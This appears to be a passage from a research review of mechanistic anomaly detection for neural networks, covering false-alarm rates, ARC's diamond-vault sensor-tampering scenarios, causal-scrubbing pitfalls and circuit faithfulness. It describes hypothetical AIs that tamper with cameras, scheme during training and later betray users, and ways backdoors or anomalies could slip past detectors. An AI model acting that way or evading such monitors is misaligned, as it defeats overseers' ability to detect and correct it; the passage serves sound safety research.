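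The detector always flags an input that uses an uncovered mechanism, because no set in the explanation accounts for it. It flags an input that uses a covered mechanism k if the other covered mechanisms form a plausibly good set without it. That happens when c − p_k ≥ 1 − η, or equivalently when

p_k ≤ η − (1 − c)

The right-hand side is the spare tolerance, the part of η left after subtracting the remainder's share, 1 − c. The false alarm rate on familiar inputs is therefore 1 − c plus the combined share of all covered mechanisms whose individual shares are no larger than the spare tolerance.

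The table applies this to a network with five normal mechanisms, which operate on 50%, 30%, 14%, 5% and 1% of inputs.

| Mechanisms covered | Coverage (share of inputs) | Tolerance η | Spare tolerance | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest three | 94% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Largest three | 94% | 25% | 19% | 20% |
| Largest four | 99% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| All five | 100% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6% |
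| All five | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

With three mechanisms covered and a tolerance of 6%, the detector flags only the inputs that use the two missing mechanisms. Raising the tolerance to 25% makes the false alarms worse, because the rule can then also leave out the mechanism with a 14% share.

The third and fourth rows are more surprising. If researchers find the last mechanism but keep the tolerance at 5.5%, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 6%. While that mechanism was missing, it used up one percentage point of the tolerance, and the remaining 4.5 points weren't enough to leave out the mechanism with a 5% share. Once the explanation is complete, the rule can leave out either of the two small mechanisms, so the detector flags both.

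With a complete explanation, the detector flags every mechanism whose share is at most the tolerance η, and it never flags any others if the explanation is incomplete and η stays the same. Completing the explanation therefore reduces false alarms only if developers also lower η.

People using the rule can't always lower the spare tolerance as far as they would like, because the rule catches a bad mechanism covered by the explanation only if that mechanism's share fits within the spare tolerance. Setting the tolerance to zero would prevent all false alarms from covered mechanisms, but it would also stop the rule from catching bad ones.

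### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate of 6% can be too high when anomalies are rare. Suppose the network receives a million inputs a day and ten are anomalous. Even if the detector catches all ten, it also flags about 60,000 normal inputs, so only about one alarm in 6,000 is real. With the tolerance at 25%, it flags 200,000 normal inputs and one alarm in 20,000 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 60,000 alarms take 5,000 hours, or a day's work for 625 people.

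For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can flag only about ten normal inputs a day, or one in 100,000. The rule flags the whole remainder, so the explanation would have to cover at least 99.999% of inputs. Coverage of 99.9% would still produce 1,000 false alarms a day. The remainder's share of inputs, rather than its share of loss, therefore has to be about as small as the anomalies' share of inputs.

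Automatic intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, make about 20 of those records suspicious. If the detector recognises all of them and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it recognises only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still real. But with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector recognises every suspicious record.

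Axelsson also considers how people react to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, but research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. They may then ignore real warnings too, even if they have time to investigate every alarm. A detector's effective detection rate therefore depends partly on its false alarm rate, because detecting an intrusion is useless if nobody responds.

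Developers of an anomaly detector could reduce false alarms by learning from earlier ones. Mark Xu described such a procedure to Filan (2023). The detector starts with a list of all the mechanisms that operated in training and flags any case that involves a mechanism not on the list. People inspect each flagged case and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list.

This would work well in the five-mechanism example, where two missing mechanisms cause all 60,000 daily alarms. If reviewers could tell which mechanism was behind each alarm, two investigations would be enough. (They would also have to lower the tolerance, or the rule could leave out the new mechanisms again.)

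Removing the false alarms would take longer if the same 6% of inputs were spread evenly over 60,000 rare mechanisms. Each would operate about once a day, and about 37% of them wouldn't operate at all on the first day. Even if reviewers investigated every alarm on the first day, about 22,000 inputs would use an unlisted mechanism the next day. With 60 million mechanisms, the first day's work would prevent only about 60 of the next day's 60,000 alarms. The list therefore helps most when the explanation lacks a few common mechanisms, which researchers could probably have found by studying more trusted inputs.

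### Ignoring the remainder or raising the threshold

The quickest way to stop these alarms is to treat everything outside the explanation as normal. The 6% of inputs that use mechanisms the explanation doesn't cover would then pass. But so would any input that uses a new mechanism, because that mechanism is outside the explanation too. The detector could catch a bad mechanism only if the explanation included it.

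Developers could instead exempt particular components from raising alarms. For example, if components outside GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit become active on sentences about kisses and necklaces, treating those components as normal would stop the false alarms on such sentences. But a backdoor could then use the exempted components without causing an alarm, unless the detector had some other way to recognise unusual activity in them.

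The other obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. This doesn't help in the five-mechanism example, where each input is either fully explained or not explained at all. But a circuit gives a graded score, and the percentiles that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report for the name-completion circuit's divergence can serve as thresholds. A detector that flags only divergences above the 99th percentile has a false alarm rate of 1% on sentences like those they tested.

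When the full network is practically certain of its answer, the detector flags the input only if the circuit gives that answer a probability below the figure listed in the table for the threshold used.

| False alarm rate | Threshold with any reference | Circuit's probability must be below | Threshold with original pairing | Circuit's probability must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.25 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.49 | 1 in 12 |
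| 0.1% | 10.81 | 1 in 50,000 | 3.85 | 1 in 47 |
| 0.01% | 12.25 | 1 in 209,000 | 5.34 | 1 in 209 |

Suppose a backdoor makes the network give "John" a probability near 100%, while the circuit gives it 2%. The divergence is −ln 0.02 = 3.9. If the detector takes its replacement activations from arbitrary sentences, it misses this anomaly at all three thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag the anomaly only if the circuit gave "John" a probability of about 1 in 50,000 or less, which is the chance of picking it at random from GPT-2's vocabulary.

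With the original pairing, in which the reference sentence differs only in its names, the detector catches the anomaly at a false-alarm rate of 1%, barely catches it at 0.1%, and misses it at 0.01%. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 false alarms a day in the million-input example, or ten for every real anomaly.

A detector could do somewhat better than these figures indicate by averaging each input's divergence over many reference sentences. The percentiles describe pairs of an input and a reference, and some references give high divergences with many inputs. One sentence, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives someone a drink, is the reference in five of the ten worst pairs. Averaging would reduce the effect of such references. But because it wouldn't change the overall mean of 5.15, many ordinary sentences would still score higher than the backdoor in the example.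 The published percentiles don't show how much the averaged scores would vary between inputs.

The false alarms also wouldn't be spread evenly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the highest divergences vary considerably with the object and the place in the sentence. Even if the overall false alarm rate were 1%, the rate for sentences about a kiss could be much higher, and reviewers might learn to dismiss those alarms without checking them.

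### Harmless novelty

The name-completion dataset has only eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask how GPT-2 would complete a sentence in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb. It might use its usual method, or it might also use a mechanism that none of the eight objects activates. In the second case, even a perfect explanation of the original dataset would not prevent a false alarm.

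The same can happen in ARC's example of a clever defence that stops a thief, if the trusted data contains no attempted robberies. The complete explanation then attributes the diamond's apparent safety only to the fact that nobody tries to steal it. However small the tolerance, the detector still flags the defence as strongly as it flags tampering. Christiano describes this as anomaly detection working "too well", and considers it a much more severe problem than the false alarms his rule can produce on familiar inputs.

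If a share n of the inputs in deployment use harmless new mechanisms and the detector flags all of them, its overall false alarm rate is

n + (1 − n) × (false alarm rate on familiar inputs)

A better explanation can reduce only the second term. With n = 0.1% and a perfect explanation, the detector in the earlier example would still raise 1,000 false alarms a day for ten real anomalies. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate on familiar inputs by testing the detector on trusted inputs that they didn't use to build it. They can't estimate n this way, because it depends on situations that are missing from the trusted data.

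Whether a more complete explanation removes false alarms also depends on what counts as a new mechanism. Xu hopes that most new situations won't require one. An AI that has learned to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen. An AI journalist covering an unexpected coup can still look at what happened, describe it and send the story to the newspaper. A detector should flag the journalist only if the journalist switches to a different way of working, such as making up the story.

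Filan was sceptical, because a definition of "the same reasoning" broad enough to prevent false alarms might also miss a takeover. An AI that commands an army might never have considered what to do if part of that army rebelled. Its response could count as the same general reasoning applied to a new problem. But at that level of generality, an AI that is always waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing on the day it acts.

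A narrow definition can instead cause false alarms. To catch the AI that waits until day 50, Xu wanted the detector to flag any check whose result changes for the first time. But an AI trained only on dates before 2023 might contain a harmless check on the year, and the detector would also flag that check when its result first changes in 2024.

Detectors without an explanation have this difficulty as well. Keenan and colleagues count it as a success that their method detects both backdoors and images unlike those in the trusted data. But in mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging an unfamiliar image is a false alarm if the network processes it in the usual way. Erik Jenner and co-authors list the difference between trusted inputs and normal untrusted ones as one thing that may make detection hard, and want experiments on how much it matters.

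### Examining only part of the causal chain

A detector can tolerate new defences by ignoring how the AI protected the diamond. Xu would accept any reason for the diamond being in the vault, but would like it to appear on camera for the normal reason, that it is in the vault.

Filan tested this with an example. During training, the AI protects the diamond by building walls. Then the devil appears and will leave the diamond alone only if the AI beats him at chess. Winning a chess game is a new way to protect a diamond, and a detector that examined the AI's planning would probably flag it. Xu suggested examining only the later part of the process, where the AI predicts what the cameras will show after a proposed action. If the AI wins, the diamond stays in the vault and reflects light into the camera as it always has.

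To do this, developers have to know which part of the network makes plans and which part predicts their results. Filan pointed out that they would need to either build the network in separate parts or find the division in a finished one. Finding the division seems about as hard as finding the mechanisms. Xu agreed that this version wasn't particularly plausible.

### Using two sensors

Christiano's proposal locates the diamond indirectly with two sensors, a camera that shows it and a pressure plate that registers its weight. With only one sensor, "the normal reason for the reading" could refer to any point in the chain of causes behind it. With two, the detector can look for the point where the chains meet. Both readings depend on the diamond being safe, whether nobody came or the AI stopped a thief, but they have separate causes when someone tampers with the sensors.

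In Xu's example, the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, they would both be on 25% of the time, but in the trusted data they are both on 50% of the time. An explanation that accounts for almost all of this pattern has to include the diamond as a common cause.

Sensor errors can also turn on both sensors when there is no diamond. If each sensor independently makes this error once in 1,000 times, both make it together once in a million times. An explanation can therefore ignore the coincidence and still account for more than 99.9% of the trusted behaviour, but it then cannot account for an input where someone has switched on both sensors by hand.

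The modified rule tries to find an explanation that meets two conditions:

1. It explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted data where both sensors are on.
2. On the new input, it explains why the camera shows a diamond and, separately, why the pressure plate registers one.

Among the qualifying explanations, the rule picks the one that accounts for as little as possible of the two sensors being on together. If even this explanation accounts for both sensors being on, the input passes.

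Xu applied the rule to an AI with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops a robber. Lever 4 switches on the first sensor and lever 5 the second. No robber appeared in the trusted data, so both building the wall and switching on the sensors are new. An AI whose only goal is to have the sensors on will choose levers 4 and 5, because they cost $2 and the wall costs $3.

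| Event | Original rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | pass | pass |
| The AI builds a wall and stops a robber | flag | pass |
| The AI switches on both sensors | flag | flag |

If the AI builds the wall, the explanation has to include the wall to account for either sensor reading. The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the trusted data already requires the explanation to include a link from a safe diamond to both sensors being on together. Every qualifying explanation therefore implies that both sensors will be on together, so the wall is not flagged as anomalous. If the AI pulls levers 4 and 5, the explanation has to include a separate cause for each reading, but it can leave out the link that makes them occur together because that link explains almost nothing in the trusted data.

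The rule doesn't require earlier examples of walls, and any remedy for false alarms caused by harmless novelty must meet this condition. But it needs an explanation in which the separate effects and their coincidence are different parts. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple explanations built from averages and covariances, but ARC mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

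Filan objected that if the AI is very good at getting what it wants, "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" might be a single cause that explains both readings. Xu replied that an explanation would have to be more detailed, because wanting a result doesn't bring it about and the AI would still have to manipulate each sensor. But Xu was unsure how accurate this answer was and found this part of the problem confusing.

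Improvements to the sensors could also cause false alarms. Suppose two people watch the cameras, and the AI keeps them healthy, helps them concentrate or gets them to talk to each other. Their judgements will then agree more often, and for partly new reasons. Xu cautiously suggested that people design such improvements themselves. For example, if they add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to collect a new trusted set, then include the sixth in the definition of normal. This works as long as they don't replace all the sensors at once, but it means people can't yet let the AI improve its own supervision.

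### Can half-finished tampering give itself away?

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can use a set of examples to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal a diamond from a vault guarded by an AI. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. It seems hard to define "the usual reason" in a way that includes this battle but excludes tampering.

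According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that events like this would cause false alarms but disagreed about how strange an event would have to be. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a slightly different drilling machine, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. Matolcsi wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm that could settle it.

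Under ARC's later proposal, developers could delete some of the AI's planned actions and ask a model to predict what the cameras would show. Inconsistent footage would suggest tampering, because an AI that does only half of what is needed to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. If the AI was defending the diamond instead, deleting half of the necessary actions may let the robber take it, but all the cameras will show that it is gone.

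Matolcsi considers this clever but sees four difficulties:

- **Nobody knows how to do it.** It is also unclear why it would need ARC's explanations. Developers can already delete parts of a plan at random or add noise to a model's activations, and Matolcsi thinks such experiments are promising.
- **There are too many combinations.** A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, since an efficient search may find the revealing ones.
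- **The AI can delegate.** If its only action is to hire people who tamper with every camera, deleting that action leaves all the cameras working. No subset gives a contradictory picture.
- **The robber may tamper too.** An honest AI then has to defend the cameras as well as the diamond, and a half-finished defence can also produce a contradiction.

An example with two cameras shows the last difficulty. Suppose the robber tries to steal the diamond and make both cameras show it still in place. The AI protects the diamond, the first camera and the second camera, which makes three actions and eight possible subsets. If it protects only the first camera, the robber takes the diamond, the first camera shows an empty vault, and the second shows the faked picture. If it protects only the second camera, the two pictures are swapped. The cameras therefore contradict each other in two of the eight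 subsets, and the detector flags an AI that did everything right. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution yet.

ARC might avoid the problem with delegation by deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions. The explanation would include the hired people's tampering with each camera as a separate fact, so deleting only one of these facts could still reveal a contradiction. This version is close to Christiano's two-sensor rule. But an honest defence also depends on many background facts, such as gravity being constant. Matolcsi does not know whether deleting that fact would also produce a contradictory picture, and he acknowledges that ARC may have had a better version in mind.

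### When developers can accept these alarms

A detector doesn't have to distinguish a clever defence from tampering if people can do so after an alarm. Christiano thinks flagging every new kind of situation may be acceptable for catching an AI that behaves well only during training. After an alarm, the developers can shut the system down, find out what it was doing and retrain it on that case. Flagging isn't enough when the developers want the AI itself to report whether the diamond is safe in situations that people can't judge.

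It also isn't enough if stopping the AI is dangerous. Xu's example is a meteor that will kill everyone unless the AI deflects it in some new way. The detector might flag the plan, and the developers might not have time to review it. In other cases they may have time but still be unable to tell whether the plan is safe.

Xu therefore thinks that flagging everything new suits a world that changes slowly, where the AI mostly does ordinary things and people have time to examine exceptions. Johnston and colleagues conclude from their experiments that anomaly detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

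Christiano adds that developers may not need to allow every new mechanism. An AI restricted to familiar ways of making the diamond appear on camera could still find plans that no human would understand, as long as the last steps, from the diamond to the picture, stayed the same. How much less useful this restriction would make the AI depends on how its reasoning is organised.

Whether people can review the alarms also depends on how many there are. If harmless novelty triggers an alarm on one input in 1,000, a million inputs a day would produce 1,000 false alarms, which about ten full-time reviewers could handle at five minutes each. That workload might be justified if it caught ten attempts at serious harm each day, but the reviewers would have to stay alert through about a hundred harmless cases for each dangerous one.

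## Can an anomalous mechanism pass as normal under a loose explanation?

An anomalous mechanism can pass as normal if the detector doesn't test the part of the network where the mechanism operates. Suppose a trigger activates a component outside the circuit, causing the network to label a picture of a dog "airplane". The developers may have shown that this component makes no difference on trusted inputs, but it could still affect the label for this picture. If the detector ablates the component while the network processes this picture, the circuit outputs "dog" instead of "airplane", which exposes the anomaly.

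Testing each input can still miss some anomalies. If the trigger appears on a picture of an airplane, the circuit and the full network both answer "airplane", and the detector passes the picture. Such a miss is often harmless, because the network would have given the same answer without the trigger. In a heist, however, the diamond is gone, so the normal mechanism alone wouldn't predict a picture of the diamond.

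### Anomalies inside the circuit

A detector that uses an unlabelled circuit can find anomalies outside the circuit but not inside it. The detector runs the circuit's components on the current input, so the circuit reproduces whatever those components do. Suppose a trigger makes the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small copy the repeated name. In the sentence about Mary and John, the circuit and the full network then both answer "John", and the detector finds no difference.

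The detector can catch this only if the explanation covers what the heads carry as well as which heads matter. If they normally carry the name that occurs only once, the detector can take their activations from a trusted sentence in which that name is also "Mary". The circuit then answers "Mary", the full network still answers "John", and the detector flags the input.

But a precise claim of this kind may not hold for every normal input. Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues (2026) that the same name-copying head can carry entirely different internal signals in sentences with different templates, while its overall role stays the same. A detector built to look for one of these signals could flag normal inputs that produce the others. Makou and colleagues present evidence that different circuits perform the same computation, but this doesn't settle the question because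 they didn't test for differences between features inside a component.

### Errors that cancel

A false claim about what a component carries can get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with a small program whose workings are known. The program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is either −1 or +1, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its mean absolute error is 2.

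Now suppose someone proposes that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing tests this by taking the last number from a random list:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| either | the same | 50% | 2 |

The mean error is (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.5 × 2) = 2, the same as before. The explanation recovers 100% of the loss, even though the program uses the last number.

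This works only because the program was already wrong. Without the extra 2, the same swaps would raise the mean error from 0 to 1. It also depends on the choice of measure, because even with the extra 2, the mean squared error would rise from 4 to 6. The post therefore advises caution with networks that perform badly on a task. Another of its tests used a program that added four digits correctly. When causal scrubbing was applied to 24 explanations of the order of addition, the explanations that got more steps wrong had higher loss.

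A detector based on the false explanation would find a difference of 2 on half of all normal lists. A threshold high enough to accept those lists would also accept small anomalies.

A false explanation can score better than the network it describes. In an example from Redwood Research, a network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. In easy mode it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard mode it gains 10 or loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network does best by guessing in easy mode, which earns 0.5 points on average, and saying "I don't know" in hard mode. If both modes are equally common, this strategy scores 0.25 on average.

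Suppose an explanation describes easy mode correctly but wrongly describes the network as giving the right answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing then treats a hard input whose right answer is 1 as equivalent to an easy input on which the network guesses 1. Half of the hard inputs therefore receive the right answer, which raises the hard-mode average to 5. Half of the easy inputs receive "I don't know", which lowers the easy-mode average to 0.25. The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the network's real score. The swaps introduce the right answers, because researchers have to know them to decide which inputs are equivalent. Comparing outputs on individual inputs would expose the mistake, since the real network never guesses in hard mode.

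### Missing inhibition

If an explanation leaves out a component that works against a behaviour, the remaining components look more powerful than they are. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a score exceeds 4. A heuristic adds 5 to the score, but on 2% of trusted inputs an inhibitory component subtracts 3 and the network answers "no". An explanation that contains only the heuristic matches the network's answer on the other 98%.

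On a new input, the heuristic and the inhibitory component are both active, and a backdoor adds 3:

| | Heuristic | Inhibition | Backdoor | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 5 | −3 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| Circuit with the heuristic only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Circuit with heuristic and inhibition | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | no |

The smaller circuit matches the full network exactly because it omits both the backdoor and the inhibition that the backdoor had to overcome. The detector takes the inhibitory component's activation from a trusted input, where it is usually 0. The larger circuit, which includes the inhibitory component, outputs "no", so the detector flags the input. Developers who choose circuits by task performance are likely to omit the inhibitory component by mistake, since removing one often improves performance.

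### Features that coincide

Researchers can't use trusted inputs to distinguish two features that always occur together on them. In ARC's trusted data, the diamond is in the vault whenever the cameras show it. Suppose a component tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, but researchers label it "the cameras show the diamond". Causal scrubbing permits the same swaps under either label, so both labels get the same score.

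The labels give different results when someone tampers with the cameras. Under the wrong label, the detector replaces the component's activation with one from a trusted input where the cameras show a diamond. The circuit then predicts a diamond on camera, as the full network does, so the detector misses the tampering. Under the right label, the replacement comes from an input without a diamond, and the detector flags the difference. But to use the right label, somebody has to know whether the diamond is in the vault, which is what the detector was meant to help determine.

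An unlabelled circuit does better here because the detector doesn't change the component's activation. That activation reflects the diamond's absence, so the circuit no longer predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. Labels therefore help when the component itself behaves abnormally, but a wrong label can hide an anomaly elsewhere.

Trusted data may not be enough to correct the label, even if the features occasionally have different values. If a camera fails on one trusted input in 1,000, the two labels permit different swaps, but the average loss will hardly change.

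### Different algorithms with the same outputs

Two algorithms can also agree on all the trusted inputs. Checking whether x > y gives the same result as checking whether x² > y² when both numbers are positive, but not when x = −3 and y = 2. If all the trusted inputs are positive, an explanation that describes only the result of the comparison fits both algorithms.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two methods of sorting a list. An explanation that treats part of a network as a single step, "sorts the list", passes the test whichever method that part uses. Algorithms that fit the same explanation may behave very differently on inputs outside the test set. The post concludes that an explanation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

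For anomaly detection, the size of an explanation's steps matters as much as their accuracy. An explanation could treat ARC's whole predictor as one step that predicts what the cameras will show. That description would be true both on an ordinary day and during a heist, so it would not flag the heist as anomalous.

### Stricter tests

One remedy is to divide the explanation into smaller steps. If researchers describe each stage of quicksort separately, causal scrubbing should reject the explanation when the network actually uses mergesort. Another is to score inputs individually, which Redwood had started doing by the time *Practical Pitfalls* appeared. In the list example, the average hides changes in the error on half of the inputs. Redwood had used averages because scoring inputs individually requires explaining more of the network's noise.

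In the discussion under the post, one of the method's developers suggested using the permitted swaps that make an explanation look worst. He thought this amounted to letting an adversary add claims to the explanation. Under Redwood Research's definition, the combined explanation permits only swaps that both the original and the addition permit.

Another commenter pointed out that an adversary who can always substitute the same value is more powerful. The list example confirms this. After a swap, the error is

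2 + (new last number − old last number)

which is never negative. However the adversary divides the inputs into equivalent groups, the old and new numbers have the same average within each group, so the mean error stays at exactly 2. An adversary who can always substitute +1 raises the error to 4 on half of the inputs, and the mean to 3. That exposes the false explanation.

Worst-case tests give less information about how wrong an explanation is. In a detector, they would probably also increase false alarms, since every normal input would have to pass under the most damaging swap available.

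### Whole components or single connections

Researchers can overrate a circuit by testing whole components instead of the connections between them. A discovery method may select only a few of the connections leading out of a component, but most tests then preserve every outgoing connection. To measure this effect in their copying task, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared under all five of their conditions, which differed in how common the words were.

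With only these connections intact, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. With every outgoing connection of the same components intact, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.85 in the largest (1.4 billion). The components were mostly the right ones, but much of the performance depended on connections that the circuit didn't include.

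A detector that works with whole components would have the same limitation. If a trigger makes a later part of the network read a head's output in a new way, the new connection starts at a component that already belongs to the circuit. The detector therefore preserves that connection as part of the circuit, so it finds no difference. Testing individual connections would reveal the change.

The stricter test needs a more complete set of connections, or it will flag normal inputs too. In this task, developers could build this set by combining circuits. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared connections and the full circuits.

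### Choosing the wrong circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the most faithful candidate circuit can be the worse choice, though developers would normally pick it. They compared circuits of equal size and measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full network's. They then tested the circuits on new prompts, mostly by counting how often each gave the same answer as the full network. This second test always used resampling.

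The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models and four automatic methods for finding circuits. It shows the share of pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts, followed by the average loss in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
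| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With resampling, a wrong choice usually lowered agreement by only a point or two. Some disagreement is also inevitable, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are close. But the 11.75-point loss with zero ablation is large enough to matter for a detector, because the chosen circuit would disagree with the network on about 12 more normal inputs in every 100.

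The worst results came from circuits made by editing published ones. On the task of predicting a later year, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, worse than chance, and the average loss was 25.52 points. Two other faithfulness measures had similar problems.

Geng and colleagues think part of the cause is that ablation changes what the circuit's own components receive. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacement activations, even if it reproduces normal behaviour poorly. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original activations on some connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversal also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, which made a reversal easier to find, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the possible places was enough.

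### Waking dormant pathways

The reversed pairs included 49 of the 50 that Geng and colleagues had selected from the resampling tests. Activations from real inputs can therefore mislead too. Each activation may be normal by itself, but an ablated network combines activations that may never occur together naturally.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how an unnatural combination can activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive. In its example, a layer has three units and answers "A" if their outputs add up to more than zero. A researcher who wants to find what distinguishes class A from class B calculates the difference between their average activations, then adds it to the activations for B.

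| Input to the layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The layer now outputs "A" in both cases, but in the first case the output comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. That output therefore doesn't confirm that the difference encodes the class, although it seems to. If the researcher moves the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, unit 3 becomes inactive and the layer no longer outputs "A".

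Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a number representing the context, the altered network still outputs "A" at a context value of 0.5. At 0.9 it outputs "C", although no natural input in the example would produce "C" at that value.

A circuit-based detector also mixes activations from the current input with activations from trusted inputs. This mixture can activate a dormant pathway. If the pathway happens to produce the full network's answer, the circuit appears to explain an input that it doesn't explain, and an anomaly can pass as normal. If the pathway produces a different answer, the detector may raise a false alarm.

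Many unnatural activations are harmless, for example when they don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to identify the harmful ones. They recommend reporting any units that become active only during a test and checking the results in different contexts, though nobody can check every context. They also trained an intervention method to produce activations closer to natural ones. In a small synthetic network, this reduced the measured distance from 0.043 to 0.024 and accuracy from 98.1% to 97.7%.

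### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi shares Filan's worry that a broad definition of normal behaviour can include the anomaly. A scheming AI behaves well in training because this helps it gain power in the long run, and it may later betray its users for the same reason. It may also have taken small subversive steps during training that nobody noticed, so the betrayal might have a precedent.

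A narrower definition would bring back the false alarms in unfamiliar situations. Matolcsi concedes that a suitable definition may exist between these extremes, but never understood why ARC believed one must exist.

Christiano is more hopeful in the ARC post that introduced anomaly detection. He imagines an AI that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network are involved in both cases, but Christiano hopes that different mechanisms make the answers vary. In training, the answers vary with the AI's beliefs about the videos while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy.

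A simple formula illustrates the difference:

f = hb + (1 − h)s

Here b is the answer the AI believes, s is the answer that would best help the rebellion, and h is 1 if the AI decides to be honest and 0 otherwise. On every trusted input, h = 1, so b accounts for all the variation in f. When the rebellion starts, h = 0 and the AI answers s. If the detector replaces h with its value on a trusted input, the circuit outputs b, so the detector flags the input whenever b and s differ.

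This works only if the explanation separates the AI's beliefs from its decision to be honest. If the explanation treats the whole calculation as one step, "gives the answer that best serves the AI's goal", the detector leaves that step running on the current input. The circuit then also outputs s, so the detector does not flag the betrayal.

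## How well do detectors without an explanation work?

Detectors that use no explanation catch some planted anomalies almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on others. A false explanation can't mislead them, but they need another standard for what is unusual. Most compare the network's activations on a new input with those on trusted inputs.

### Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The detector first calculates the average μ of the activations on trusted inputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For a new input with activations x, the distance is

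D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With one activation, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. With several, Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted activations hardly vary.

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

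D = √[(x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19]

| Activations on the new input | Straight-line distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The input with activations (1, −1) is closer to the average in straight-line distance. But its Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as large, because one activation went up while the other went down, which rarely happens on trusted inputs.

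This takes little compute, since it needs only one ordinary run of the network per input. But the distance depends only on averages and pairwise relationships, so it misses anomalies like Neyman's, where only the product of three activations changes.

### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a test for such detectors out of "quirky" language models. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. When the prompt mentions Bob instead of Alice, the models follow a fixed, fallible rule for the task. Six of the tasks show what the rules are like:

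| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum right? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
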